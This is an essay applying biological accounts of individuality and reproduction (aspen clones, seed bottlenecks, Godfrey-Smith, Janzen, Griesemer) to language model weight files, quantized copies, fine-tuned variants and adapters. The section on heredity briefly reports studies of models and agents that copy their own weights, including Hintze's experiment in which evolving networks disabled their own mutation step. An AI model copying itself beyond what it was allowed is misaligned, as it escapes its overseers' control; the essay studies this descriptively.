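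This is good evidence of selection inside a genet, but not necessarily of selection between ramets. Healthier cells may have outgrown damaged ones in the growing tips before anyone took a cutting. Growers also decide which trees to propagate. Earlier surveys of plants disagreed, and several found no selection. Keyne Monro and Alistair Poore provide more direct evidence from an experiment. They grew a red seaweed under changing conditions and, as Clarke reports, found that differences within a clone allowed it to adapt without sex. Clarke describes the long-term importance of such selection as controversial, but Godfrey-Smith's argument requires only that it can happen, and the experiment seems to show that it can.

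### Does a genet grow old?

If a genet is one long-lived individual, we might expect it to age. Ally, Ritland and Otto (2010), in *Aging in a Long-Lived Clonal Tree*, looked for signs of aging in the aspens of Riske Creek, British Columbia. An aspen clone is either all male or all female, and they chose 20 male clones so that they could measure fertility by the average number of viable pollen grains per catkin (the hanging flower cluster) on each tree.

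A clone's age is hard to establish because the first trunk has usually rotted away. Ally and colleagues estimated it from mutations, comparing 719 trees at 14 places in the DNA where short repeated sequences mutate often and, as far as anyone knows, harmlessly. They took a clone to be older the more its trees differed at these places.

Older clones had less viable pollen. The clones had lost 8% of their fertility on average, and the oldest had lost more than three quarters. Clone age alone accounted for about a third of the variation between clones, and the link remained after the researchers allowed for soil moisture and damage to the trees. The age of the individual trunk accounted for only about 4%, an effect that narrowly missed statistical significance.

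Their explanation is that selection does not maintain abilities a plant is not using. While a clone spreads through its roots, a mutation that slows root growth is a disadvantage, but one that spoils pollen is not, so it can persist. They also considered whether the mutations spread because they helped the clone grow. Trees with poor pollen did not grow faster, and clones with poor pollen were not reliably larger, but these measures were rough and the researchers did not rule the idea out. They also could not rule out changes in how genes are switched on and off.

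The speed of the decline is very uncertain. If the oldest clone dates from the retreat of the glaciers about 10,000 years ago, fertility falls by about 0.006% a year. If the youngest clones are only as old as their oldest tree rings, 71 years, it falls by 0.16% a year. At these rates, a clone would lose its sexual function after 500 to 20,000 years. The study compared 20 clones at one time and did not follow any of them as they aged, so its conclusion that "aging is inevitable in aspen clones" is stronger than the evidence supports.

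Dating Pando has proved even harder. *Mosaic of somatic mutations in one of Earth's largest organisms, Pando* also estimates age from mutations, and puts Pando's between about 12,000 and 37,000 years. Reviewers for the journal eLife doubted that the sequencing was thorough enough to tell mutations from errors. One noted that trees close together were barely more alike than trees far apart, and took this as a sign that many of the supposed mutations were not real.

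The decline in pollen can't show whether the genet or the ramet is the individual. It appears to favor Janzen because it looks like aging and seems to follow the age of the genet more than that of the trunk, so a young trunk in an old clone would have an old clone's pollen. But Ally and colleagues describe the clone as a "population of ramets" in which mutations accumulate, and biologists expect this of any population that reproduces without sex. A bacterium that has just divided also carries the harmful mutations its ancestors picked up. Whether the decline is aging or the decay of a lineage therefore depends on whether the genet or the ramet is the individual.

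### What each count is good for

Whether we count ramets or genets matters because it can change which plant we consider fitter. Suppose two aspen seedlings take root in the same year. A century later, one has 500 trunks and two surviving seedlings, and the other has 5 trunks and ten surviving seedlings. The first is far ahead if we count ramets, but the second has five times as many offspring if we count genets. The pollen study suggests that the two measures can also diverge in real aspens, since an old clone may keep spreading through its roots while it becomes less and less able to father seeds.

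Counting genes instead of plants does not avoid the choice. Clarke observes that when a cow eats grass and puts on weight, its body contains more cells and so more copies of its genes, but nobody says those genes have become fitter. We count only the copies that reach a new individual, so we still need to know what a new individual is.

Ramets are the natural unit for anyone who studies births and deaths. A trunk sprouts, matures, ages and dies within a span that people can record. A genet dies only when all its ramets are dead, which may not happen for thousands of years. Ramets also have fairly clear edges and specialized parts such as roots and leaves. A biologist who wants to know whether some strawberry plants are outcompeting others of the same clone has to count ramets, because the whole clone is a single genet.

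Pando's 47,000 trunks belong to one genet and are all the same sex, so the grove can reproduce by seed only with another clone of the opposite sex. Someone who counted trunks instead of genets would miss this and might mistake the grove for a thriving population. The genet is also the right unit for explaining why aspens send up new trunks. By spreading, a genet reaches more water and light and reduces the risk that one fire or landslide will kill all of it.

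Some botanists prefer a smaller unit than either, the module, which is a shoot or root tip that can grow and produce further tips. Clarke argues that each of the three groups starts from a different feature of familiar animals. Those who care most about sex choose the genet, those who focus on boundaries choose the ramet, and those who focus on which parts can pass on their traits choose the module. In a pig, all three features belong to the same animal, so there is no need to choose between them.

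Clarke asks what those features do for the pig, and answers that they control where heritable differences in fitness can occur. A pig's skin cells may vary, and some may divide faster than others, but their mutations cannot reach the next generation. Lasting evolutionary change therefore comes from differences between pigs rather than from selection among their cells. For Clarke, something is an individual to the extent that it has mechanisms that determine the level at which selection can act in this way. Plants can qualify even if their mechanisms are quite different from those of pigs.

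On this account, individuality comes in degrees, and one plant can contain individuals at several levels. If the ramets of a strawberry clone differ in heritable ways that affect how many runners they produce, they are individuals to that extent, and a new ramet is an offspring. If whole clones also differ in heritable ways that affect how well they spread and set seed, the genet is an individual too, and the new ramet is also part of the genet's growth. Clarke recommends models that measure selection at each level separately, so biologists don't have to choose one level in advance.

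Clarke's test is hard to apply to an aspen grove, because showing how much selection acts at each level would require long records of trunks, seedlings and mutations, and few such records exist. Other biologists may not need them. Yilmaz and Dupré (2025), in *Plant Individuality*, argue that different fields call for different approaches, and they look for individuals in the systems that coordinate a plant's hormones and sugar supply. On that approach, the strawberry's runner matters for as long as it carries something between the two plants, whatever genes they share. Clarke's test is more useful for deciding what counts as an offspring, because it is directly about inheritance and selection.

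## Seeds and single cells: the fresh start as the mark of a new individual

A strawberry runner and a dandelion seed formed without sex both give rise to a plant with almost the same genes as its parent. But the tip of the runner is already a shoot with many cells, while the dandelion has to grow its root, stem and leaves from a single cell. Some biologists think this difference separates reproduction from growth. On their view, a new individual begins when the life cycle narrows to one cell, or something not much bigger, and the body has to grow again from there.

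Biologists call the narrow stage a bottleneck. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, credits the idea that a bottleneck marks a new individual to John Tyler Bonner and Richard Dawkins. Parent and offspring need not differ genetically. By this criterion, Janzen's dandelion is a great many plants rather than one huge scattered tree, because each seed began as one cell.

Clarke (2013) notes that biologists can make different predictions about whether a trait will spread depending on whether they treat a bottleneck or sex as the mark of a new individual. The choice between ramets and genets also affects their predictions.

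### Two imaginary seaweeds

Dawkins (1982) argued in *The Extended Phenotype* that growth can only add to or modify what is already there, while reproduction lets a body start again. He made the point more simply in the 1989 edition of *The Selfish Gene*, with two imaginary seaweeds that have straggling branches and reproduce asexually. In splurge-weed, branches of any size break off, drift away and keep growing. It multiplies the same way it grows, except that the pieces separate. Bottle-wrack sheds single cells, each of which can grow into a whole plant. These are ordinary cells of the parent, with the same genes as the rest.

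Suppose both seaweeds would do better with a different layout, such as one thick stem that feeds all the branches. A drifting piece of splurge-weed already has a layout. It can grow new tissue in a new pattern, but the old tissue has to keep it alive in the meantime, so evolution can only remodel a working plant. Because a bottle-wrack spore has no layout yet, a mutation that changes how its first few cells divide can change the position of everything that grows later. Dawkins compared this to an engineer going back to the drawing board, and he doubted that complex organs could evolve in a plant like splurge-weed.

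Most mutations that act so early will do harm, because so much later growth depends on the first steps. The bottleneck makes more kinds of change possible, but it does not make any one of them likely to be useful.

His second reason concerns timing. Every bottle-wrack starts at the same stage and passes through the same sizes in the same order, so a gene can come to act at a particular point in life, for instance by stiffening the stem once the plant is large enough to need it. Pieces of splurge-weed start at all sizes and ages, so they have no shared starting point from which a gene's action could be timed.

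The last reason is about heredity. If a mutation arises in one cell of a splurge-weed branch, the next piece to break off may contain both mutant and normal cells, and so may the pieces that later break off from it. A bottle-wrack plant grows from a single spore, which either has the mutation or lacks it, so almost every cell in the plant will match the spore.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a fraction $p$ of a plant's cells carry the mutation, and each new plant starts from $n$ cells drawn at random. The chance that a new plant starts out mixed is

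$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

With one founding cell the chance is zero. With ten founding cells, and a mutation in a fifth of the parent's cells, it is about 89%. On average, a share $1/n$ of the variation at this gene lies between the new plants and the rest lies within them. One founding cell therefore puts all of the variation between plants, and ten founding cells put only a tenth of it there. (Cells in a real fragment are neighbors and often close relatives, so a fragment would usually be less mixed than a random sample of the same size.)

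Selection among plants can act only on differences between plants. Dawkins therefore concluded, in a passage Clarke quotes, that a geneticist looking at plants that spread by many-celled runners would see a population of cells rather than a population of plants.

### What a single-celled start does

A bottleneck thus has two effects. A mutation in the first cell reaches the whole new body, and a change early in growth can alter everything that develops afterwards. Both occur in Dawkins's seaweeds, but they can occur separately, and only the second involves growing the body again from the start.

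Pinot meunier, the champagne grape with a mutation in the outermost layer of its growing tips, shows the first effect clearly. The mutation makes an ordinary Meunier vine only somewhat smaller, because the inner layers are normal. In 2002 the researchers Paul Boss and Mark Thomas described a vine derived from the outer layer alone. It was a dwarf, and it grew flower clusters where a grapevine normally has tendrils. The mutation had existed for centuries, but growers had not seen what it could do to a whole plant because cuttings always included the normal layers too.

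According to Clarke, all the cells of a fern shoot descend from a single cell at its tip. When this cell divides, one of the two new cells takes over its role and the other goes on to form the shoot. A mutation in the tip cell therefore reaches everything the shoot grows from then on. But the older stem and roots remain in place, and the fern does not return to an earlier stage of life. If passing through one cell were enough to make a new individual, ordinary fern growth would continually produce new individuals.

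Uniform cells also matter for cooperation. Most cells in an animal's body die without contributing to the next generation, so a mutant cell that got more than its share of reproduction could spread at the expense of the others. Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds* reports that the biologists Joan Strassmann and David Queller suggest frequent restarts from a single cell keep such cheats in check. If all the cells in a body recently descended from one cell, a cheat has few unrelated cells to exploit, and a body founded by a cheat contains only cheats.

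This benefit does not explain how bottlenecks first evolved. In a thesis on the evolution of individuality, Ryan argues that saying they evolved to make selection act on whole bodies reverses cause and effect, since the bottleneck is supposed to bring about that selection. As an alternative, he offers a simulation in which each cell either cooperated with its group or did not, and also carried a trait that influenced how many cells founded each new group. Even when the groups began with many founders and conditions did not favor cooperation, cooperation and smaller founding numbers evolved together. Groups with few founders started small but ended up larger than the others. Selection acted only on cells at first and came to act on groups as the bottleneck narrowed.

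Clarke disputes the assumption that a body's cells must be uniform for it to count as an individual. In a maple grown for its white-edged leaves, the white parts contain no chlorophyll. Buds sometimes revert to plain green and grow faster. They would outcompete the rest of the tree if gardeners did not cut them off, and the tree would then be better able to feed itself. Clarke also notes that flowering plants, which evolved later than ferns, have many dividing cells in each growing tip, so they have lost the single-celled stage that ferns pass through as they grow. Uniformity is therefore a poor test of individuality, at least in plants. This objection does not affect Dawkins's argument about starting the layout again, which does not depend on keeping the parts of a body from competing.

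### Godfrey-Smith's three measures

In chapter 5 of *Darwinian Populations*, Godfrey-Smith treats the bottleneck as a matter of degree and adds two other measures. All three apply to "collective" reproducers, whose parts, such as the cells of a body or the animals in a herd, can themselves reproduce.

The second measure is how far a collective leaves reproduction to specialized parts. In mammals only the cells that produce eggs and sperm can give rise to a new animal, and in a honeybee colony the queen and the drones reproduce while the workers do not. The third is integration, or how much the parts depend on one another and divide the work between them. In *Individuals*, Godfrey-Smith simplifies each measure to a score of 0, ½ or 1. By his criteria, a human, an aspen, a sponge and a buffalo herd come out roughly like this:

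| | Bottleneck | Separate reproductive line | Overall integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Aspen sending up a new trunk | ½ | 0 to ½ | 1 |
| Sponge growing from an egg | 1 | 0 to ½ | ½ |
| Buffalo herd splitting in two | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A new aspen trunk starts from a group of root cells much smaller than a tree but larger than a single cell. Godfrey-Smith calls this a partial fresh start. Aspens set aside no separate line of reproductive cells, and a root that feeds one trunk can also produce another. The integration score applies to a single tree, whose leaves and roots cannot live without each other. The grove would score lower because most of its trees can survive alone.

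A sponge is harder to place. Godfrey-Smith notes that biologists usually consider sponges integrated enough to be organisms, but a sponge has no organs or nerves, and its eggs and sperm develop from cells that had other functions. A sponge can also regrow from a broken fragment, which gives it a much lower bottleneck score. The score therefore applies to a particular way of multiplying, and a species that multiplies in several ways can have several scores.

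When a buffalo herd splits, each half consists of animals that were already adults in the old herd. Nothing has to develop again except perhaps some social ties, most adults can breed, and losing any one animal makes little difference to the rest. Godfrey-Smith asks why we should not also describe a human birth as only the reproduction of cells that then arrange themselves in a certain way. His measures distinguish the two cases because a baby develops from one cell into an integrated whole and half a herd does not.

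Godfrey-Smith gives no total score above which growth becomes reproduction, and a low score on one measure does not cancel a high score on another. The bottleneck is the most relevant of the three measures to the difference between growth and reproduction. The other two are more relevant to whether the whole reproduces, rather than its parts.

### Bacteria, butterflies and cuttings

A bacterium is a single cell that divides into two, so it never passes through a narrower stage. If reproduction required a narrowing, bacteria would never reproduce, which is absurd for the same reason as the rule that offspring must be genetically new. The criterion would no longer distinguish anything if we said that a bacterium is always at its bottleneck.

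Godfrey-Smith avoids the problem by limiting what his three measures apply to. He calls bacteria and other cells simple reproducers, because they contain their own machinery for reproducing and are not made up of smaller reproducers. Viruses and genes are scaffolded reproducers, which depend on machinery outside themselves. He says the measures do not seem to help with either kind. This limit is sensible, since it is usually obvious when one bacterium has become two. The bottleneck is useful for many-celled bodies, where new cells appear all the time and we have to decide which ones begin a new body.

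Even in biology, a narrowing is not enough to mark a new individual. When a caterpillar turns into a butterfly, many of its cells die and much of the body develops anew, yet nobody counts the butterfly as its offspring. Godfrey-Smith's explanation is that one caterpillar can become only one butterfly. If the members of a population could only replace themselves one for one, some could do better than others only by surviving while others died, and the population would keep shrinking. The kind of reproduction that matters for evolution must be able to increase numbers as well as rebuild bodies.

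Biofilms are communities of microbes that form slimy layers on surfaces. Ereshefsky and Pedroso (2012) argue in *Biological individuality* that biofilms are good candidates for individuals even though they have no reproductive bottleneck and do not form lines of parents and offspring. They conclude that Godfrey-Smith's account is too restrictive and prefer Hull's interactor account. Other philosophers reply that selection acts mainly on the separate microbes. But even if a biofilm is an individual, that does not refute the bottleneck as a test of reproduction, because something can be an individual without having offspring.

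Cuttings are a harder case. A Pinot meunier cutting adds a vine and has to grow new roots, but it starts with a length of stem and buds that already have their three cell layers. A seed would not inherit the mutation in the outer layer, because the vine's pollen and egg cells come from the second layer. The cutting therefore passes on the feature that makes Pinot meunier a distinct variety only because it avoids a single-celled stage.

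Botanists call Pinot meunier a chimera. Godfrey-Smith uses the word more strictly, for an organism that combines cells of different origins, and calls an organism a mosaic if it starts out uniform and becomes mixed through mutation. A vine grown from a cutting is a chimera in this sense if it is a new individual, because it began life as a mixture. If it is only another piece of the original plant, then that whole plant, now scattered across many vines, is a mosaic. The choice of word therefore cannot settle whether taking a cutting is reproduction, because that question has to be answered before choosing the word.

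A cutting is at most a partial fresh start by the bottleneck criterion. It can still be an offspring by the more permissive standard that Godfrey-Smith applies to strawberry runners, since cuttings multiply, vary and pass on their differences. According to Clarke, all the pink grapefruit in the world come from one branch found in 1906. Evolution can evidently proceed without a full fresh start, but a fresh start adds the chance to rebuild the body from the beginning.

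### What would count as a fresh start for a model

A fresh start does not require any matter from the parent. In an exchange over Godfrey-Smith's book, the philosopher Daniel Dennett described an imaginary couple, Herb and Alice, who have their DNA sequenced. A computer combines the two sequences as sex would, a laboratory builds the resulting DNA, and doctors place it in a human egg, which may be another woman's. The baby, Hal, grows from that one cell, and Godfrey-Smith agreed that he is Herb and Alice's child even though they needed to supply only their DNA sequences.

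Models also pass on patterns without passing on matter, so they could have something like a bottleneck even without material overlap. But people and computers do all the copying and training, which makes models more like Godfrey-Smith's scaffolded reproducers than like animals, and his scores were not designed for such things. Looking for a model's equivalent of a single cell would be a mistake. A model also doesn't start with fewer weights and grow more. Olmo 3 7B had as many before its first training step as after its last.

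A better counterpart to the width of a bottleneck is how much of the earlier model's structure remains when the new model's training begins. "Structure" here means the arrangement of weights that earlier training produced and the abilities that depend on it. The amount can range from all of it to none, when training starts from random weights. A developer could also keep the weights in some layers and randomize the rest, which would be closer to the aspen's partial narrowing.

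The comparison is imperfect because a seed leaves its parent's body behind but keeps a full set of genes, which guide the growth of the next body. A neural network contains no such compact set of instructions. If a developer discards the old weights, the rebuilding has to be guided from outside the network, by the training program and the data. The old model may have written some of that data, so the amount of old structure present at the start doesn't determine how much the new model later takes from the old one.

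## Exact copies of a model's weights

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied several language models, including Meta's Llama 3 8B. The Llama weights came from a public mirror, a site that hosts copies of files released elsewhere, and their SHA-256 hashes matched those of Meta's official files. In practice, changing even one bit of a file changes its hash, so the match shows the copies were exact.

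The four questions are easy to answer for such a file. We can count the copy and the original as two files. The copy has all of the original's weights but none of its physical material. Someone can use it or make further models from it without training it first. If Meta had altered the original before it was copied, the copy would have the same alteration. But these answers lead to three different verdicts, depending on whose account of reproduction we follow.

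### One type, two tokens

Philosophers call a general pattern a type and each particular instance of it a token. The word "banana" contains three types of letter and six tokens, because *a* appears three times and *n* twice. Meta's file and the mirror's file are two tokens of one type, since they hold the same numbers in the same order but deleting one leaves the other in place.

People use the word "model" for both a type and an individual copy of that type. *AI Identity* (2026) identifies a model by its weights, its design and how it was trained, and lists a hash of the weights as one way to establish that identity. These criteria identify the type. A hash cannot show which of two identical files is a copy of the other, or how many more there are. We need records, such as download logs, to find that out.

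The philosopher David Chalmers uses "model" for the abstract pattern. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), he holds that models do not change over time, whereas running instances change during a conversation. A model in this sense can neither reproduce nor develop, because changing one number in a sequence of weights gives a different sequence. Godfrey-Smith writes that "reproduction is a matter of tokens" (particular things rather than types), and the same is true of development. The question of whether Llama 3 has reproduced is therefore about particular files.

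We could also count tokens other than files, such as loaded copies of the weights or single conversations. To run a model, a computer copies its weights from storage into working memory, where one set of weights can handle many conversations at once. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to fix a home internet connection, and ask whether it is one agent or 18. They want to know which AI the law should hold responsible, so they look for lasting units with stable goals.

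In studying reproduction, it makes sense to count weight files rather than conversations. People make new models from stored weights, and a conversation normally leaves those weights unchanged, so nothing that happens in it reaches a later copy.

### Three verdicts on the same copy

On Godfrey-Smith's permissive view, copying a model's weights file is reproduction, because the copy is a new file of the same kind as a particular earlier file and exists mainly because of it. Computers do all the copying, but this does not rule out reproduction, since infected cells do the same for HIV. An exact duplicate can count as offspring because his account requires it to be a separate individual but not to differ from its parent in any other way.

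Moving a file differs from copying it because the computer deletes the original after writing a copy to another disk. There is one file before and one after, so the move is closer to development, like a caterpillar becoming a butterfly, than to reproduction, although we could also call it a birth and a death.

Janzen's reasoning about dandelions leads to the second verdict, that all copies of Llama 3 8B are parts of one scattered individual. This individual grows when somebody downloads the model and dies when the last file is gone. Godfrey-Smith points out that this is a stronger claim than calling the dandelions tokens of one genetic type, because two tokens of a type can still be parent and offspring. On Janzen's view, the parts belong together because they share an origin. If another laboratory arrived at the same weights independently, its files would be of the same type but not part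 of the same individual.

In one respect this view suits files better than plants. Dandelions and aspens accumulate mutations, so one part of a clone can have an inherited advantage over another, which is impossible among exact copies of a file. People may copy one file a thousand times and ignore another, but only because of where the files are or who found them. On the other hand, each file is complete and works without the rest, unlike the branches of a tree. Godfrey-Smith's objection about bacteria still applies.

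On Griesemer's account, copying a model's weights is neither reproduction nor growth. The new file, like a photocopy, contains no material from the original, and it does not develop because it arrives complete. Arriving complete might not by itself rule out development, since Griesemer allows for "null development". But his example is a chemical cycle that regenerates itself, and a file has no machinery for doing that. The original does not develop either, because copying leaves it unchanged.

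Godfrey-Smith's verdict is the most useful for tracking the files. For instance, a developer who wants to withdraw a faulty model has to find and delete each copy separately. But someone who wants to know how many different models a laboratory has produced should count a million downloads of the same model as one, as Janzen would.

### Heredity without variation

Biologists often estimate the heritability of a trait from the slope of the line that relates offspring to their parents:

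$$b = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(P, O)}{\operatorname{Var}(P)}$$

Here $P$ is the parent's value for the trait, $O$ is the offspring's value, and the slope $b$ is the covariance of the two divided by the variance among parents. If we copy each of a hundred different models once and compare some property of their weights, every copy matches its original, so the slope is exactly 1. If we instead start with a hundred copies of Llama 3 8B, the variance among parents is zero and the slope is undefined, even though copying would preserve any difference between them.

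Identical copies can still behave differently, because the software that runs them usually chooses each word partly at random. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, report that this randomness makes the results of a single uncompressed model vary by about 1%. These differences are like those between two cuttings planted in different soil, and later copies do not inherit them.

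Selection can still act on a mixture of models. Suppose that 1% of the files on a network are copies of model A, the rest are copies of model B, and people copy A twice as often. The ratio of A to B then doubles every round. After ten rounds it has gone from 1:99 to 1,024:99, and A makes up 91% of the files. Soon almost every file is a copy of A, and selection has little further effect. More rounds won't produce a new model, because every file is an exact copy of A or B.

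For this reason, *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) concludes that a language model that copies its own weight file replicates but cannot evolve. Researchers have studied AI agents that do this, but inheritance works the same way whether a person or a program starts the copying. Selection tends to lower mutation rates in living things too, because most mutations that have any effect are harmful. But it never lowers them to zero, partly because more accurate copying takes time and energy. Files are easy to copy perfectly, since anyone can compare hashes and replace a damaged copy.

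### Networks that copy themselves with errors

Hintze also tested what happens when the copies do vary. Each "organism" was a tiny language model with 10,761 weights. The ancestor had learned to produce one text of about 2,000 characters, most of it a computer program. When run, the program loaded the network's weights, changed some at random, and saved the result as a child. The child then produced its own text from the altered weights. The weights were therefore the genome, and the text was more like a body. A random error in producing the text could harm an organism, but its child did not inherit it.

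The rest of the text was a table of moves for a simple game in which the player catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. The ancestor's table handled 40 of 80 trials correctly. An organism that handled $c$ trials correctly had a fitness of $1.2^c$, so each additional success raised its expected number of children by 20%. An organism whose program did not work had a fitness of zero. The parents of each generation had 100 children in total.

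Hintze tried four mutation rates, with 100 populations at each, for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, every weight had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, or about one changed weight per child. At the lowest, about one child in 31 had any changed weights.

Scores rose a little at every rate and then stalled. Organisms whose programs still worked averaged only 57 to 60%. In a separate experiment, where the networks were retrained in every generation and could vary only the table, one lineage reached a perfect score in 107 steps, so the game itself was not too hard.

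Meanwhile, more and more organisms stopped working. The program took up about 70% of the text, so most mutations to the text damaged the program. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out through what biologists call mutational meltdown, in which harmful mutations accumulate faster than selection removes them.

Twelve populations at that rate survived because they evolved to stop mutating. The same two-character change arose independently in each population, and nearly all the working organisms had it. It was in the line of the program that altered the weights, and it made the computer skip the rest of that line, so the program copied the weights without changing any. The change spread because perfect copiers have no offspring with new harmful mutations. If mutations kill 10% of other organisms' offspring, a perfect copier leaves about 11% more survivors in every generation.

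Hintze then tried to prevent this by assigning zero fitness to any child identical to its parent. All 80 populations under this rule died out, some from meltdown and some because too few children differed from their parents. The rule was especially severe at the lowest mutation rate, where about 97% of children would have been identical to their parents by chance.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to large models. Hintze tried only a few sizes and settings, and leaves open whether a better design could avoid the problem. The networks were also fragile, because one wrong character in the text could stop the program from working. Large models seem to tolerate small random changes better. Felicio disturbed models of 1 to 72 billion weights in several ways, including by adding random noise to the weights, and found that their word choices changed gradually as the disturbance grew. A large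 model with a few altered weights would therefore probably keep working, but random changes to billions of weights seem unlikely to add up to a new skill.

The advantage of perfect copying is more likely to apply to large models too, because it requires only that harmful mutations outnumber helpful ones. Large models would not have to evolve perfect copying, since an ordinary copy command is already exact.

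### Quantized copies

Quantization produces a copy with deliberate errors. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, which allows 65,536 different values, while a 4-bit version allows only 16. In a simple method, the software takes a group of perhaps 128 weights, chooses a step size $s$ for the group, and replaces each weight $w$ with the nearest multiple of $s$:

$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right)$$

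The rounded file holds different numbers, so it is a new type. Many different originals would round to the same result, so nobody can recover the original from it. Lossless compression, by contrast, only stores the same model in another form. Helcig and colleagues describe a method that shrinks 16-bit weights to about 11 bits each and can restore every bit.

To find out how closely a quantized copy follows the original, Helcig and colleagues compare their predictions for the next token:

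$$\sum_k \min\bigl(p(k),\, q(k)\bigr)$$

Here $p(k)$ and $q(k)$ are the probabilities that the original and the copy assign to token $k$. An average overlap of 0.99 means the two models would choose the same token 99% of the time if their random choices were matched as closely as possible. The researchers' own copies reached about 99% overlap with 5 to 6.6 bits per weight. Several 4-bit Llama copies that other groups had released reached 95 to 96%.

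One test used 15 answers written by Alibaba's model Qwen3 8B, 6,531 tokens in all, to check which token a 5.7-bit copy would have chosen at each point. The copy agreed with the original 98.1% of the time. The disagreements were minor, such as synonyms and punctuation, and none introduced a factual error. Small differences matter more when the copy writes by itself, because each word affects the ones that follow. If disagreements occurred independently at 1.9% of tokens, only about 15% of 100-token passages would contain none.

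With very few bits the resemblance disappears. Felicio found that 94 to 100% of the models' first choices changed at 2 bits per weight.

Test scores don't reliably show these changes. Helcig and colleagues kept average scores within about 1% of the original's at 3.6 to 4.7 bits, and at 3.3 bits in a model where they left some layers uncompressed. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Equivalency* that a copy can lose some correct answers and gain as many others, leaving its total unchanged. They conclude that "no quantized model acts identically to its base parent". Copies that differ from the original equally often can also vary greatly in quality. Felicio compared two copies of Google's Gemma 3 4B made by pruning, which sets some weights to zero. Their first choices differed from the original's at nearly the same rate, but one lost 33 points of accuracy and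 the other gained about 5.

A quantized copy is a borderline case. Like an exact copy, it works without further training, but it differs from the original, and further copies keep the difference. Quantization therefore supplies some of the variation that exact copying lacks. This variation is limited, because simple rounding with the same settings always gives the same result, and rounding that result again to the same values changes nothing. So quantized models do not keep accumulating changes as a line of plant cuttings accumulates mutations. Saving the quantized version over the original is not development in Griesemer's sense, because the model does not gain the capacity to reproduce.

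Whether the quantized "children" of IBM's Granite 3.1 count as copies or as different models may therefore depend on the number of bits. A 6-bit version could reasonably count as another copy of Granite, while a 2-bit version might behave so differently, and probably so much worse, that it would have to count as another model.

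## Fine-tuned models: a new individual or the same one changed

Fine-tuning applies the ordinary training step to a finished model, changing its weights so that it will behave differently. Quantization also changes the weights, by rounding them, but it is meant to keep the model's behavior the same.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, measured how far fine-tuning moves a network's weights. They started with networks trained to recognize objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and fine-tuned them on chest X-rays, other photographs, clip art and quick sketches. They also trained networks of the same design on the same pictures from random weights. The distance between two sets of weights is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. On the other photographs, a fine-tuned network ended up about 165 from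 its base, while one trained from random weights ended up about 797 from that base.

Fine-tuning changed the network's later layers more than those near the input. The researchers also scored how similarly two networks respond to the same pictures at each depth, with 1 for a perfect match. For the X-rays, the fine-tuned network and its base scored 0.62 at the first layer but only 0.05 in the last group of layers. Layers near the input pick out simple features such as edges, and later layers combine those features for a particular task.

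A fine-tuned model starts with all of its base model's structure and keeps part of it, unlike a seed, which starts afresh. Whether the fine-tuned model is a new individual also depends on what happens to the old weights.

### What happens to the old weights

If a laboratory trains its only copy of a model further and saves over the old file, there is still one model, so nothing has reproduced. The model has developed in the ordinary sense of the word, like an aspen trunk that has grown for another season. By Griesemer's definition it may not have developed, because the old model could already serve as the source of others. Unlike a tree, which adds new wood around the old, a fine-tuned model has its old numbers replaced and gains no new ones. It can also lose abilities as well as gain them, as a caterpillar does when it becomes a butterfly.

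Developers usually keep the base, though, and many groups may train variants from it, so the result resembles an aspen grove. The case is easier to judge if we separate copying the base from training the copy, which people tend to describe as one step. Copying adds a model, so on Godfrey-Smith's permissive view it is reproduction, and the training that follows is the new model's development. A follower of Janzen could still count the base and all its variants as one scattered individual. That is less convincing here than it was for exact copies, because the variants differ, pass their differences on to later copies, and may be copied more or less often as a result.

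The aspen comparison also fails because a sapling no longer exists once it has become a tree, whereas a base model remains on disk, unchanged, alongside the variants trained from it. Neyshabur and colleagues found that they could even begin fine-tuning from some checkpoints saved before the base model had finished its own training, with no loss of accuracy on the new task. An unfinished stage of a model can therefore have offspring long after the model is complete, while a grown tree can no longer reproduce as a sapling.

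A stored base model does not change with age, so a variant made from a ten-year-old file starts with exactly the same weights as the first variant did. A young trunk in an old aspen clone, by contrast, starts with the mutations that the roots have accumulated over centuries. The stored model is more like frozen bacteria, which microbiologists can thaw years later and grow beside their own descendants.

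When the base model survives fine-tuning, it can also be unclear which file is the new one. Suppose one laboratory copies its base and trains the copy, while another trains the original file and then restores the base from a backup. Both end up with the same two sets of weights, but in the second laboratory the original file now holds the fine-tuned variant. This difference doesn't matter for studying inheritance, because in both cases the variant's weights came from the base's.

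An adapter leaves the base model unchanged, so one computer can hold a single base in memory and switch between many adapters. Adapters are more like the branches of an oak than the trunks of a grove, because they would all be useless if every copy of their base disappeared. Unlike a branch, which helps feed its tree, an adapter has no effect on its base.

A developer can easily end this dependence. With LoRA, the adapted layer uses the sum $W + BA$, so the developer can do the addition once and save the result as an ordinary full-sized file. Apart from rounding, the merged file behaves exactly like the base with the adapter attached, and it can run without the base. This raises the same doubt as the violet whose runner a deer steps on. It would be odd if adding two tables of numbers created a second model while leaving the model's behavior unchanged.

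We could avoid this puzzle by treating the adapter as the thing that reproduces. People copy adapters, train them further and pass them on, as Gilestro did, while the base stays the same. An adapter would then be one of Godfrey-Smith's scaffolded reproducers, like a virus that relies on a cell. This works for adapters that share one base, but less well when people alter the base too, since what an adapter does depends on the base weights $W$ as much as on its own weights $BA$.

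### Ten variants against four

Treating fine-tuning as growth rather than reproduction can change which of two models counts as more successful. Suppose one base model has ten variants, and three of those have two, four and six variants of their own. A second base model has four variants, none of which has variants of its own yet. Including the base models, the first family has 23 models and the second has 5.

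If variants are growth, each family is one individual with no offspring. The first is larger, as one aspen clone may have more trunks than another, but neither is fitter. If variants are offspring, the first base model has ten and the other has four, so the first is two and a half times as fit. The twelve later models count among its descendants but do not add to its fitness, because they are the offspring of its variants.

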